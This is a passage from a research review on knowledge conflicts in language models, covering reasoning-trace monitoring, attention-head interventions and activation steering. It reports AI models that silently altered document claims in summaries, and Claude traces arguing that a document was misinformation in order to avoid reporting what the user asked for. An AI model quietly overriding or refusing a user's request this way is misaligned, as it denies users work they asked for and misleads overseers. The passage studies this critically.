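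The samples are also small, with each model contributing between 3 and 13 of the 71 pairs. Only GPT-4o, with 12 pairs, had reasoning that was reliably less similar when its answer changed. Its reasoning cited specific facts in one condition and disclaimed specific knowledge in the other.

In pairs of opposite answers from models with a separate thinking mode, the hidden reasoning was less similar (0.709) than the reasoning in the replies (0.787). Jeripity Venkata suggests that the reply obscures differences that the hidden reasoning preserves. Nearly all of the gap came from 13 Gemini pairs. The figures also cover only pairs with opposite answers, so hidden reasoning may simply vary more in general.

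The models' self-rated confidence was somewhat informative. On obscure subjects, the correlation between a model's rating and whether it had known the answer beforehand was 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Models also tended to give lower ratings when they followed the false claim. The paper recommends that monitors watch confidence instead of arguments, but the link to knowledge is too weak for an overseer to tell which individual answers to trust. The ratings were also clustered at the top of the scale, with 91% of Gemini's at 5 out of 5.

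Claude's ratings appeared unrelated to its decisions when the paper combined all conditions. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to Claude confidently following documents that the prompt had told it to set aside. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the correlation of −0.587 in the subset that includes those cases, or with the earlier study, in which Claude gave the document's answer to only 5 of 100 questions under a similar instruction. A more likely cause is a third condition, in which the model had to answer from the document alone and a high rating meant confidence in the document.

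### What an overseer can learn from a trace

Traces are most useful when they mention a conflict. Luo and colleagues found that Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned many conflicts in their traces without telling the user, so a program that searched the traces could add the missing warnings. The same program would miss many of the conflicts that Claude raised only in its answers. It would also sometimes predict the wrong action, because Claude did the task less often than its traces suggested it would.

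Outright contradictions between the reasoning and the answer seem to be rare. Jeripity Venkata searched 2,263 responses that followed a false claim and confirmed one in which the reasoning had concluded that the document was wrong. Zahraei and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to reason in writing before summarizing. The models committed to reporting the document and then failed to do so in at most 0.4% of cases. An overseer can therefore give some weight to a trace that states a clear decision, at least for models like these.

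Many reasoning traces contain no decision about the conflict. In 13.4% of GPT-4o's responses to contradicting documents, the summary changed the claim, but the reasoning covered matters such as the document's structure and included nothing about the change. A reader couldn't detect the change without comparing the summary with the document. Asking for written reasoning didn't prevent the changes. It widened the FaithGap in 17 of the 22 versions, and for Llama-3.1-70B the gap rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

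In 65.1% of the Claude traces that the researchers could classify, the model argued that the document was misinformation or otherwise untrustworthy and used this as a reason not to report its claim. Zahraei and colleagues regard this as the most dangerous pattern in practice, because the reasoning looks responsible. It is also one of the easiest to catch for an overseer who has the user's request, because the model explains in the trace why it isn't doing what the user asked. An overseer who sees only the trace might mistake the reasoning for good judgment.

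None of these studies edited a trace to see whether the answer would change, so they can't show that the written reasons produced the decision. Reading more such traces wouldn't show it either. An overseer can test whether a document determined an answer by rerunning the request without the document, or with its claim reversed, and comparing the results.

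## Evidence on which attention heads and layers decide

Rerunning a request without its document can show that the document determined the answer, but not how. Researchers who have a model's weights can also change one component inside the model and check whether the answer changes. Most have used prompts like "The capital of France is Lyon. What is the capital of France?"

### From the false sentence to the last token

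Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced how GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads, processes such prompts. They knocked out components by setting their output to zero, then measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed. A large change shows that the answer depended on the component, but a small change is weaker evidence that it didn't, because other components can compensate. They also knocked out single connections by stopping the last token from attending to a chosen word.

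The results suggest three stages. In the early layers, the feed-forward layers (the second part of each transformer layer) add information the model associates with each word to that word's vector. Attention heads then pass the question to the last token, first the relation, "capital of", and then the subject, "France". In the later layers, other heads bring in the candidate answers. When the model answered from parametric knowledge, blocking attention to the false capital made the right answer more probable, but blocking attention to the country's name in the false sentence made the right answer less probable. So the false sentence also helps the model recall "Paris" by mentioning France.

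Attention heads can do part of factual recall themselves. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head in GPT-2 small whose weights turn a country's vector into the names of capitals, even when the vector is taken from before the first layer.

Both candidates reach the last token as additions to its residual stream, and the one with the higher total score is more probable. No component has to compare the two sources. If the score for "Lyon" is one unit higher than the score for "Paris", "Lyon" is about 2.7 times as probable.

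Jin and colleagues also put a true sentence and a false one in the same prompt. GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, but it now copied that answer from the true sentence instead of recalling it. The confirmation bias that Xie and colleagues observed may partly work this way, with parametric knowledge affecting which passage the model copies. However, the true sentence came first in the prompt template, so its position could also explain the preference.

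### Turning one head up or down

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) began the search for individual heads in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They measured how much each head adds to the scores for "Paris" and "Lyon" by applying to its output the same matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores. This measurement misses a head's effects through later components and doesn't show what would happen if the head behaved differently, so they also multiplied the outputs of promising heads by various factors.

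In Pythia-1.4B, one of the 384 heads stood out for promoting the memorized capital of a country. Multiplying its output by −0.7 raised the share of answers taken from the context from 26% to 86.2% across 62,992 prompts, and cut memorized answers from 43% to 4%. About a third of the gain came from prompts that the model had originally answered with neither city. The change also made the model follow the context about equally often for common and rare countries.

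A negative multiplier reverses a head's effect rather than just removing it, so the head now counts against the answer it used to support. The result therefore shows that this head can control the answer, but not that it normally does. Getting the model to give memorized answers was much harder, and strengthening the same head raised their share only to 50%.

The head was also specialized. The words its weights promote most strongly are mostly geographical, and on a dataset covering other kinds of facts, the same intervention made both memorized answers and answers from the context less common. Yu and colleagues conclude that the head holds knowledge of one domain rather than promoting memorized answers in general.

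### Heads that suppress copying

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of facts, in prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small continued with the false answer in 96% of 10,000 cases. Attention contributed more to this outcome than the feed-forward layers, and almost all of the competition between the false answer and the memorized one took place after the first five of the model's 12 layers.

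Two of the model's 144 heads supplied about 70% of the opposition to the false answer. Both attended mainly to the word "Google" and lowered its score, but did little to raise the score of "Apple". Multiplying these two heads' attention to that word by five raised the share of cases in which the true answer beat the false one from 4% to 50%. Changing three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised that share from 30% to 50%. A head can therefore favor parametric knowledge by suppressing the answer given in the context, without recalling anything itself.

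Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the study and confirmed most of its findings on the same two models. They also found that GPT-2 small's top prediction was the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 questions, although the original paper describes the model as completing all of them correctly. In many of the supposed conflicts, the model may therefore have had no firm knowledge of the true answer.

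More than half of the prompts were about vehicles or electronics, where the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". Strengthening the two heads made the true answer win in these categories and in one about the internet and telecoms. In all the others, the false answer still usually won.

Rewording the prompt had about the same effect as changing the heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the unfinished sentence with a direct question, GPT-2 small gave the true answer in 49.8% of cases, compared with 5.0% for the original format, though the two sets of prompts weren't identical. Combining the question with stronger heads raised the reported rate to 94%, but this falls to about 64% if the 1,403 replies that gave neither answer are counted. Such replies would be expected if the heads suppress copying without supplying an alternative.

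The researchers then tested Llama-3.1-8B. One head strongly promoted the false answer, but switching it off raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%, and strengthening the two heads that most favored the true answer did no better. Either the answer depends on more heads in this newer model, or measuring each head's contribution separately doesn't identify the heads that matter.

### Memory heads and context heads

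Jin and colleagues divided the influential heads into memory heads, which promote the answer from parametric knowledge, and context heads, which promote the answer in the prompt. They found them with path patching, a form of activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run of a model into another. To score a context head, they:

1. ran the model on the original prompt and recorded every head's output;
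2. ran it again with "Lyon" replaced by a meaningless token, and recorded the outputs again;
3. ran the original prompt with every head fixed at its first output, except the one being tested, which received its output from the second run.

If "Lyon" loses its lead over "Paris" in the third run, the tested head was carrying information about "Lyon". Because the other heads are fixed, the change can't have passed through them. This test gives stronger evidence of cause than simply knocking out the head, which also removes everything else the head was doing.

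Jin and colleagues then removed the heads that worked against the source they wanted the model to use. Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, removing context heads raised the average share of memorized answers to questions about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. The heads they had identified with these questions also affected answers to other questions, but often less. In GPT-2 XL, the share of memorized answers about which continent a place is in rose only from 41.5% to 53.1%. They did not measure how the removals affected the models' other abilities.

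### Heads that change sides

The division into two kinds of head came from conflicts stated in a single sentence. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, added a fluent paragraph describing the false capital's landmarks and culture, and the division broke down. In Gemma-2B, they took the four heads whose removal most helped the context answer when the conflict was a single sentence. For two of the four, removal had the opposite effect with the paragraph. Removing one of them raised the probability of the context answer by 0.13 with the sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. (The paper calls these four "context heads", but by Jin and colleagues' definition they would be memory heads with the single sentence.)

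Removing too many heads at once could also undo some of the gain. With the paragraph in the prompt, the right answer had a probability of 0.03. This rose to 0.12 when the researchers removed the head whose removal helped most and to 0.24 when they removed the top three, but fell to 0.14 when they removed the top ten.

The researchers explain both results with a two-layer model small enough to analyze by hand. Its second-layer head can attend to a word that it should copy or to a subject whose fact it has learned. It copies when

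exp(C₁) · C₃ > exp(C₂) · C₄

and otherwise recalls. C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the word and to the subject, and C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it writes the corresponding answer. The first layer's head marks which word to copy. If a researcher removes that head, the second one stops copying and starts recalling. A method that had classed both as context heads would remove the second as well, and the recalled answer would go with it. What a head does depends on its input, and earlier heads shape that input.

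### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues designed their method, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), around this problem. It first tests the effect of scaling each head's output up and down on four examples, each in three versions: with no conflict, with a one-sentence conflict and with a paragraph-long conflict. It keeps only the heads for which scaling helps, or at least does no harm, in all three versions, and selects the best five or ten for scaling up and for scaling down.

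To answer a question, JuICE first runs the model unchanged and saves the selected heads' outputs. It then runs the model again on the same prompt and adds a multiple of each saved output to the same head's output, positive for some heads and negative for others. In a single run, adjusting an early head would alter the input of a later one, which could reverse the later head's effect on the answer. Because the saved outputs come from the unchanged run, adjusting one head doesn't affect the size or direction of the adjustment to another.

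The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of fact, when the prompt contained a false paragraph, except in the first column, which shows the unmodified models' accuracy with no false text. "Heads removed" is Jin and colleagues' method, and "One run" is JuICE without the first run.

| Model | No false text | False paragraph | Heads removed | One run | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
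| Gemma-2B | 78.1 | 0.2 | 42.4 | 52.7 | 73.4 |
| Llama2-7B | 82.5 | 0.2 | 54.5 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 78.7 | 0.4 | 39.2 | 73.7 | 84.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 77.0 | 1.8 | 62.3 | 63.4 | 66.5 |
| Phi-2 | 62.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 50.2 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 59.8 | 0.0 | 43.2 | 51.6 | 63.5 |

In three of the six models, JuICE restored accuracy to at least its level without the false paragraph. The stored answers were therefore still recoverable even when the models almost never gave them. The second run added between 3 and 21 points. In Llama3-8B, one run already gave most of the improvement over removing heads, so that model gained more from choosing heads that work across conflict types, and scaling them instead of deleting them, than from the second run. The benefit for that model was smaller on paraphrased prompts, where its accuracy with the false paragraph was 70.7%.

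JuICE can also push a model toward the context, but less reliably. On a set of search questions with swapped names, it raised Llama3-8B's rate of context answers from 18.5% to 35.3%. For three of the six models tested, a method that adjusts only the output probabilities did clearly better on these questions. Someone has to choose which source JuICE favors, because it cannot determine which one is right.

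### The part played by feed-forward layers

Studies of retrieval emphasize the feed-forward layers more. *ReDeEP* (2024) compares accurate and unsupported answers to questions with retrieved passages. When the model knew the true answer, the copying heads captured more of the passage's content, and certain feed-forward layers added less parametric knowledge to the residual stream, than in unsupported answers. The paper uses this difference to detect unsupported answers and tries to prevent them by strengthening the copying heads and weakening those feed-forward layers.

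Jeripity Venkata cites the same two failures, weak copying and excess parametric knowledge, to explain why irrelevant text makes models give up correct answers. But both failures would make a model rely more on its parametric knowledge, so they can't explain why it abandons that knowledge.

*ParamMute* (2025) tests causation more directly by suppressing feed-forward layers that it links to unfaithful answers. Suppressing these layers increased models' use of the context more than suppressing middle or randomly chosen layers did, and suppressing the bottom layers did the most harm, so the choice of layers matters. But removing suppression while keeping the rest of the method raised the paper's measure of reliance on parametric knowledge by only about 0.8%, so suppression itself contributes little on that measure.

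These results are compatible with those on attention heads, because feed-forward layers can supply much of the information that heads later carry to the last token. In GPT-2 XL, knocking out the early feed-forward layers changed the answer's probability considerably, while knocking out the late ones had little or no effect. *MemoReason* (2026) cites evidence that some feed-forward neurons, called "entropy neurons", suppress copying from the context, and that switching them off changes how models answer in a conflict.

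### Where a conflict becomes visible

Two studies used probes to find which layers of a model's residual stream show a conflict between the evidence in a prompt and the model's own knowledge. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) found no sign of conflict in the early layers. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) trained probes to distinguish prompts with such a conflict from prompts whose evidence agreed with the model's knowledge. The probes succeeded in the middle layers but were less accurate in later ones.

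The scores for the memorized answer and the context answer separate in later layers than those where the conflict appears. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the residual stream into token scores after every layer in their 31 models. In every model family, a clear gap between the two answers opened only in the second half of the network. This method is less reliable in early layers, so the choice may begin to form before the method can detect it.

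A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The first of the two probing studies could also predict which source Llama3-8B would use before it answered, which is closer to the decision but still a correlation. Broader signs of a conflict are weaker evidence. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports that conflicts concentrate a model's final vectors in fewer dimensions. The differences are 0.03 to 0.06 on its measures, and the paper treats the effect as a general response to unfamiliar input.

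Researchers need a different test for conflicts within a model's parameters, because there is no contradicting text whose effect they can trace. Augenstein measures these conflicts with semantic entropy, which is high when a model's repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning.

### Whether the context erases the stored answer

A model that answers "Lyon" instead of the correct "Paris" might have lost "Paris" from its internal state, or "Paris" might still be there with a lower score than "Lyon". In *Simulated Adoption*, Zhang and Lin (2026) examined the geometry of the residual stream to find out which happens. They gave Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B exam questions with misleading statements, and kept only the cases in which a model switched from the right answer to the suggested wrong one. The right answer's score fell sharply in these cases, mostly in the last fifth of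 the layers.

Before scoring, the model divides its final vector x by its length, so the score of a token with output vector w is

score = (x / ‖x‖) · w

Shrinking x has no effect on the scores. If the context adds a component at right angles to the correct answer, x becomes longer, and the division lowers the correct answer's share. Zhang and Lin call this dilution. They calculated the ratio of the old length to the new one, which was 0.978 for Llama, about 1.01 for Qwen and 1.06 for GLM, and concluded that dilution occurs only in Llama. But by their formula, a ratio of 0.978 would lower the score by about 2%, which is far too little to explain a collapse even in Llama.

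They favor another explanation, in which the context rotates the vector away from the right answer without erasing it. Their evidence is the cosine between the change in x and the right answer's output vector, which would be −1 if the context directly suppressed the answer and 0 if the two were at right angles. It averaged −0.115 for Qwen, −0.060 for Llama and −0.146 for GLM. However, a value near zero is weak evidence of a special mechanism, because almost any two vectors are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, random vectors typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. The averages are negative enough to suggest that the context pushes partly against the right answer.

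An unchanged vector length also doesn't show that the vector still contains the right answer. JuICE gives better evidence that the answer survives, because it recovered stored answers by rescaling outputs the model had already produced. By contrast, *Context Is King* (2026) reports that when a prompt gives relations between concepts that contradict the learned ones, the internal arrangement that drives the answer follows the prompt and overwrites the stored one. Both results may be right, since a model can rebuild its working representation for one prompt while its parameters keep the original fact.

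### One-word answers in small models

Most experiments that intervened on heads used open models with at most 13 billion parameters, many of them not trained as assistants. The prompts usually called for an answer of one or two words, so researchers could study a single position, the last token before the answer. Competition between sources at one position can't explain how a model comes to use both in a sentence, as in "The document says Lyon, but the capital is Paris." The trauma protocols and summaries described earlier involve hundreds of token positions.

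The prompts also rarely included an instruction about which source to use. A head that promotes "Lyon" may just be copying a recent word, and the experiments don't show whether it would respond to an instruction to use the document. Minder and colleagues varied that instruction and found that a single direction in the model's activations could shift the choice of source.

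## Steering the choice along one direction in the model's activations

A direction in a model's activations is a vector with the same number of dimensions as the residual stream. Researchers can add it to the stream or remove it while the model runs. The experiments on attention heads needed a separate search for each model, and sometimes for each kind of conflict. If one direction controlled how much a model relies on its context, researchers could turn that reliance up or down without such a search. They might also learn how a user's instruction takes effect inside the model. Minder and colleagues looked for such a direction in Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral-v0.3 7B and Gemma-2 9B.

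### Two prompts that differ only in the instruction

Each test item is a pair of prompts with the same passage and the same question. One prompt tells the model to consider only the context, and the other tells it to ignore the context. If the passage gives London as the capital of France, the right answer is "London" for the first prompt and "Paris" for the second. Pair accuracy is the share of items on which the model answers both prompts correctly. A model that always follows the passage or always ignores it scores zero.

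The researchers first fine-tuned the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples of this task. They then used activation patching on the fine-tuned model, copying the outputs of whole attention layers at the last token from the run with one instruction into the run with the other. Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. Both runs used the same passage and question, so only the instruction could have caused the difference.

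The copied outputs could have carried the answer itself or only a signal about which source to use. To find out, Minder and colleagues used the model itself to translate its intermediate vectors into words, layer by layer. When they switched the model toward the passage, the passage's answer remained improbable until after layer 24. So layers 12 to 16 seem to bring in the instruction, and later layers then load the corresponding answer. Layer 24 was important for loading either answer.

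This set of layers is one of several that switched the answer, so it is not a complete list of the layers involved. In an earlier version, the researchers chose some layers by hand and reported a slightly different set. The feed-forward layers mattered less than attention at the last token. Copying all of their outputs raised the probability of a different stored answer to at most 54%, while copying the attention outputs of seven layers raised it to 86%.

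### Replacing one component of the vector

Minder and colleagues then looked for a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16. They trained a unit vector u on pairs of prompts. They repeatedly replaced the component along u in one prompt's run with the component from the other's, adjusting u until the model gave the other prompt's answer.

Once they had u, they could steer the model without a second run by setting that part of the vector to a fixed number c:

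h′ = h − (u · h)u + c·u

Here h is the residual stream vector at the last token, and u · h is its component along u. The formula sets that component to c and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers each, with h = (5, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8). The component of h along u is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Removing it gives (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). Setting the component to −6 then adds −6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−3.6, −4.8), which gives (−0.4, −7.2). The calculation is the same in Llama-3.1-8B, where the vectors have 4,096 numbers.

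A steering value of −6 makes Llama answer from its parametric knowledge, and +6 makes it answer from the context. The researchers chose these values on separate validation examples. The scale differs between models, and Gemma needed −100 and +150 for the same effects.

Researchers tested the direction by deleting the instruction about sources from the prompt and setting c instead. In the fine-tuned model, pair accuracy was 83% with steering and 95% with the written instruction. In the ordinary instruct model, which had never been trained on the task, steering along the same direction gave 73%, much higher than the written instruction did. Fine-tuning therefore can't have created the direction from nothing.

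In the base model, which has had no post-training, steering scored 0% when the prompt contained no examples. Minder and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of training in following instructions. With ten worked examples in the prompt, steering the base model beat both the written instruction and the steered fine-tuned model. Steering did little for a fine-tuned version of the base model, perhaps because its parameters had moved furthest from those of the model in which the researchers found the direction.

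The steered prompts still had a system message telling the model to answer "considering the provided context", so at −6 the model ignored a passage it had been mildly encouraged to use. A company that steered its assistant this way could override a user's instruction about which source to use, and no one could tell from the prompt.

Steering toward the context worked best when the model could copy the answer from it. In the arithmetic test, models did better when the passage stated a false value for the whole expression than when it changed one part and the model had to work out the rest. A user who asks what follows from a document needs the model to do this kind of reasoning.

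### A direction made from averages

Minder and colleagues trained their direction to switch answers. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, used a simpler method called a difference in means. They selected questions that a model answered correctly in five phrasings but got wrong after reading a false passage. They ran each question once alone and once with the passage, averaged the last token's vector over each set of runs, and subtracted one average from the other:

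v = (average for the question alone) − (average for the passage and question)

They then steered the model by adding a multiple of v at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes toward parametric knowledge and a negative α toward the context. This formula shifts the component by a set amount, while Minder and colleagues' formula fixes its final value. In the two-number example, adding −9u would also give (−0.4, −7.2), because 3 − 9 = −6. But if the component started at 10, the same shift would bring it to 1, not −6.

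Lou and colleagues chose the layer where the cosine similarity between the two averages was lowest, excluding the final layer. This was layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 21 in Qwen3-8B, and 16 in both Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Adding a passage changes the vector's direction most at that layer, but the model may choose a source at a different one. Still, when the researchers tried each layer in turn, steering generally worked best near the selected layer.

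The table gives results on NQ-Swap, a set of search questions whose passages contain swapped names. Each figure is the percentage of replies that contained only the answer in question, so a reply with both answers counts toward neither figure.

| Model | Own answer, unsteered | Own answer, steered toward it | Passage's answer, unsteered | Passage's answer, steered toward it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
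| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 | 56.8 | 49.4 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 | 54.6 | 36.7 | 56.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8 | 80.9 | 52.6 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2 | 59.0 | 45.8 | 60.2 |

Steering moved every model in the intended direction, but by very different amounts. Llama gained 23.1 points toward its own answers and only 6.1 toward the passage's. Lou and colleagues also compared their method with others, including Minder and colleagues' direction, which did almost as well on Llama, at 53.5% and 52.3%, but much worse on Gemma's own answers, at 58.6%.

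As the steering strength α changes, the share of replies giving each answer changes smoothly, but individual replies often mention both answers at intermediate values. In one example, the passage attributed the song "White Wedding" to Dido. At α = 2, the model replied, "The context points to Dido, while the parametric answer is Billy Idol." The paper counts this as a failure because the reply never settled on Billy Idol. A user who had named no source would probably find this reply more useful than either name alone.

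### From false sentences to documents, memories and rules

Lou and colleagues make the broader claim that the direction represents a general preference for information in the prompt. They took the direction from NQ-Swap and used it to steer toward the context on seven tests of other kinds. The table gives Llama's scores with the paper's error margins.

| Test | What the prompt supplies | Unsteered | Steered |
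|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | Retrieved passages with false claims | 62.0 ± 1.2 | 82.0 ± 0.5 |
| CRAG | Retrieved web passages | 23.7 ± 0.8 | 25.8 ± 1.0 |
| LoCoMo | Long conversations | 8.5 ± 0.4 | 13.2 ± 0.9 |
| LoCoMo-Plus | An earlier conversation and a later message | 32.7 ± 1.1 | 36.7 ± 1.3 |
| LongMemEval | Past chats with a user | 43.2 ± 0.9 | 45.4 ± 1.1 |
| IFEval | Rules about the reply's form and content | 33.6 ± 1.0 | 35.0 ± 1.2 |
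| FollowBench | Rules of several kinds | 14.5 ± 0.6 | 14.9 ± 0.7 |

RGB shows by far the largest gain, but it is the test most similar to the conflicts used to derive the direction. Its passages are deliberately false, and a reply scores a point for repeating the false answer. Steering made a model name Dominic Thiem instead of Andy Murray as the 2013 Wimbledon champion, and date the release of GPT-3 to 2010 instead of 2020. The prompts gave no instruction about which source to use, so a user who wanted the facts would call this overreliance on context.

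The memory tests are better evidence of transfer, because the answer is in the conversation and the model can't have learned it in training. Qwen3-8B had the largest gain there, from 28.2 to 45.4 on LoCoMo-Plus. The results for rules are much weaker. All four models improved on IFEval, but only Mistral's gain, 4.3 points, was clearly larger than the error margins. Llama's gain was 1.4 points, about the size of the margins (an appendix gives 3.0, which doesn't match the scores).

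The rules in IFEval are also part of the present request, not retrieved context. If the direction makes a model pay more attention to everything in its prompt, it could help the model use documents and memories as well as follow rules. It would then not help when a document and the request disagree, because it would increase the influence of both.

The examples in the appendix list positive strengths, such as 1.5, for changes toward the false passages in RGB, but the paper defines a positive strength as pushing toward parametric knowledge. Lou and colleagues may have reversed the sign for these tests, but a reader who followed the formula as printed would steer the model the wrong way.

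### How much of the direction concerns conflict

The direction is calculated by subtracting the model's average activations with a passage from its average activations without one, so it may largely represent whether a passage is present. Lou and colleagues tested this by building two more directions the same way, one from passages that supported the right answer and one from irrelevant passages. The three directions were very similar, with cosines between 0.875 and 0.899. Some of that similarity comes from the calculation itself, because all three directions use the same average for the question alone.

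The steering results are more informative. The researchers used each of the three directions to steer Llama toward its own answer. The table shows what percentage of replies contained only that answer when Llama was not steered, and how many percentage points each direction added.

| Test set | Unsteered | Gain, conflicting passages | Gain, supporting passages | Gain, irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
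| ParaConflict | 15.9 | +70.6 | +56.7 | +58.1 |
| MacNoise | 46.2 | +27.3 | +20.9 | +15.9 |
| MemoTrap | 67.1 | +17.0 | +4.6 | +8.2 |
| CounterFact | 36.0 | +18.4 | +10.1 | +13.1 |

Lou and colleagues reasonably conclude that the direction captures more than general sensitivity to context, because conflicting passages gave the best direction every time. But directions derived from irrelevant passages, which contradict nothing, produced 48% to 82% of the same gain. Much of the effect therefore comes from making the model behave as if it had read no passage.

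Steering also damaged answers when there was no conflict. The researchers took bare questions that Llama had answered correctly and steered the model toward its own knowledge. Since these prompts contained no passage, steering that only chose between sources would not have changed the answers. Accuracy fell from 100% to 98.0% on ParaConflict and to 80.8% on MacNoise. Steering toward the context lowered it to between 85.5% and 91.7% across the four sets. A system that steered every request would lose accuracy even when the document was harmless, so it would need to detect conflicts first.

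### Replies that steering spoiled

Steering can also stop a model from producing a usable reply. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, warn that a rate becomes misleading if steering changes which replies are counted in its denominator. This changed one of their own estimated effects by a factor of four. They fix the set of questions before steering and keep all of them in the denominator.

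Lou and colleagues say they keep all replies in the total too, but one appendix table gives rates for "valid" generations only, and the number of these falls as steering gets stronger. On MacNoise, Llama had 1,047 valid generations without steering, 749 at the strength selected for steering it toward its own knowledge, and 159 at a slightly higher strength. The last column below gives the rates recalculated assuming every lost reply was a failure.

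| Test set and target | Unsteered | Steered, valid replies | Steered, lost replies counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict, own answer | 15.9% | 85.6% | 84.4% |
| MacNoise, own answer | 46.7% | 72.4% | 51.8% |
| MemoTrap, own answer | 67.0% | 85.6% | 63.8% |
| CounterFact, own answer | 36.1% | 48.1% | 34.9% |
| ParaConflict, passage's answer | 81.8% | 98.8% | 74.6% |
| MacNoise, passage's answer | 27.3% | 43.8% | 29.5% |
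| MemoTrap, passage's answer | 30.1% | 58.0% | 53.1% |
| CounterFact, passage's answer | 60.8% | 63.0% | 58.5% |

Two large gains remain, and four of the eight become losses. If some replies were lost for reasons unrelated to steering, the last column makes steering look worse than it is. But the number of lost replies rises so steadily with steering strength that steering probably caused most of them.

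The same appendix table conflicts with the claim that a single setting transfers. Lou and colleagues write that they chose the strengths on NQ-Swap alone and kept them for each new dataset, so the strength toward the model's own knowledge should be the same throughout. But the table lists 1.6 for ParaConflict and MacNoise, 2.8 for MemoTrap and 3.0 for CounterFact. The direction may well transfer, but its strength appears to need adjusting for each kind of prompt.

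The ranking against other methods is also unreliable. Lou and colleagues bold their own 55.5% as the best result for steering Llama toward the passage, although two other methods in the same column scored 56.8% and 57.2%. They also bold their 45.4 on LongMemEval, where another method scored 46.8. In addition, they swap the attributions for JuICE and the method that removes attention heads. These problems don't affect the comparison between steered and unsteered models, but the claim to have beaten the alternatives needs checking.

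### Conflicts in computer code

All of these tests look for a short answer in the reply. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) tried steering on longer output from Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They asked a model to solve a programming problem and noted which Python functions and operators it used. They then gave it the same problem again, adding a statement that Python had removed one of these. If the first solution called "sorted", for example, the new prompt might say that "sorted" no longer exists, or that an identical function called "new_sorted" has replaced it.

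The situation is realistic because programming languages change after a model's training ends. The models still used the old function or operator in most cases, unlike the many models that readily adopted a false answer from a passage. Telling them about a replacement didn't help, and they were less likely to write correct code around the new function than when they were told only that the old one was gone.

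To steer the model, Bae and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish the two kinds of reply. They then took the average difference in activations between prompts with and without a conflict, and kept only the part along the probe's direction. They measured success as the percentage of replies that switched to the desired source, out of those that had not already followed it. Each cell in the table gives two percentages, the first for steering toward the model's own knowledge and the second for steering toward the prompt.

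| Task | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 6.4 / 2.4 | 21.4 / 23.7 | 20.0 / 1.0 |
| Olympic winners | 0.0 / none to switch | 1.0 / 20.0 | 3.8 / 24.0 |
| Code, HumanEvalPlus | 31.3 / 16.3 | 31.8 / 17.1 | 26.1 / 10.5 |
| Code, MBPPPlus | 0.0 / 23.9 | 41.2 / 6.0 | 20.0 / 5.7 |

Steering failed most of the time in every cell, and no model size or steering direction was consistently easier. Some of the percentages are based on very few replies. Each experiment used 100 prompts, and the 8B model already kept its own answer about capital cities in nearly all conflicts, so the 20.0% for that task is probably one reply out of five. The 41.2% for code fits 7 replies out of 17.

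For removed functions and operators, the scoring also favors steering toward the prompt. A reply counted as following the prompt if it didn't contain the old function or operator, so a program could pass even if steering had garbled it.

The direction transferred only weakly from questions to code. When Bae and colleagues built it from the question-answering tasks and applied it to code in the 8B model, 12.6% of the replies switched. The abstract describes this figure as an improvement over a random baseline, but the results section reports it as the success rate itself. Probes trained on questions also transferred poorly, classifying code replies at close to the 50% expected from guessing in most layers, although accuracy reached 80.65% in the 8B model's best layer. Bae and colleagues conclude that the models represent conflict mainly in ways specific to each domain, which is evidence against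 a single direction that works for every task.

### Steered by a direction or decided by it

As with single attention heads, a direction that can change a model's answer isn't necessarily the one the model normally uses to choose it. A large change to the activations along that direction might alter the output directly, without affecting how the model chooses between sources.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found that a direction that seemed to steer models toward a meaning was mostly promoting an answer letter. They built it from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", and it steered models toward the intended meaning. When they reassigned the letters so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", the same direction still raised the original target letter's score relative to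 the alternative by 3.00 units, while the score for the intended meaning fell by 0.33. On another dataset, steering followed the meaning more than the letter, so the result depends on the task. The study didn't involve knowledge conflicts, but three of its four models were also in Lou and colleagues' study, and the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, is closely related to the Qwen model they used. A direction for choosing sources could likewise turn out to promote something simpler, such as copying a recent name.

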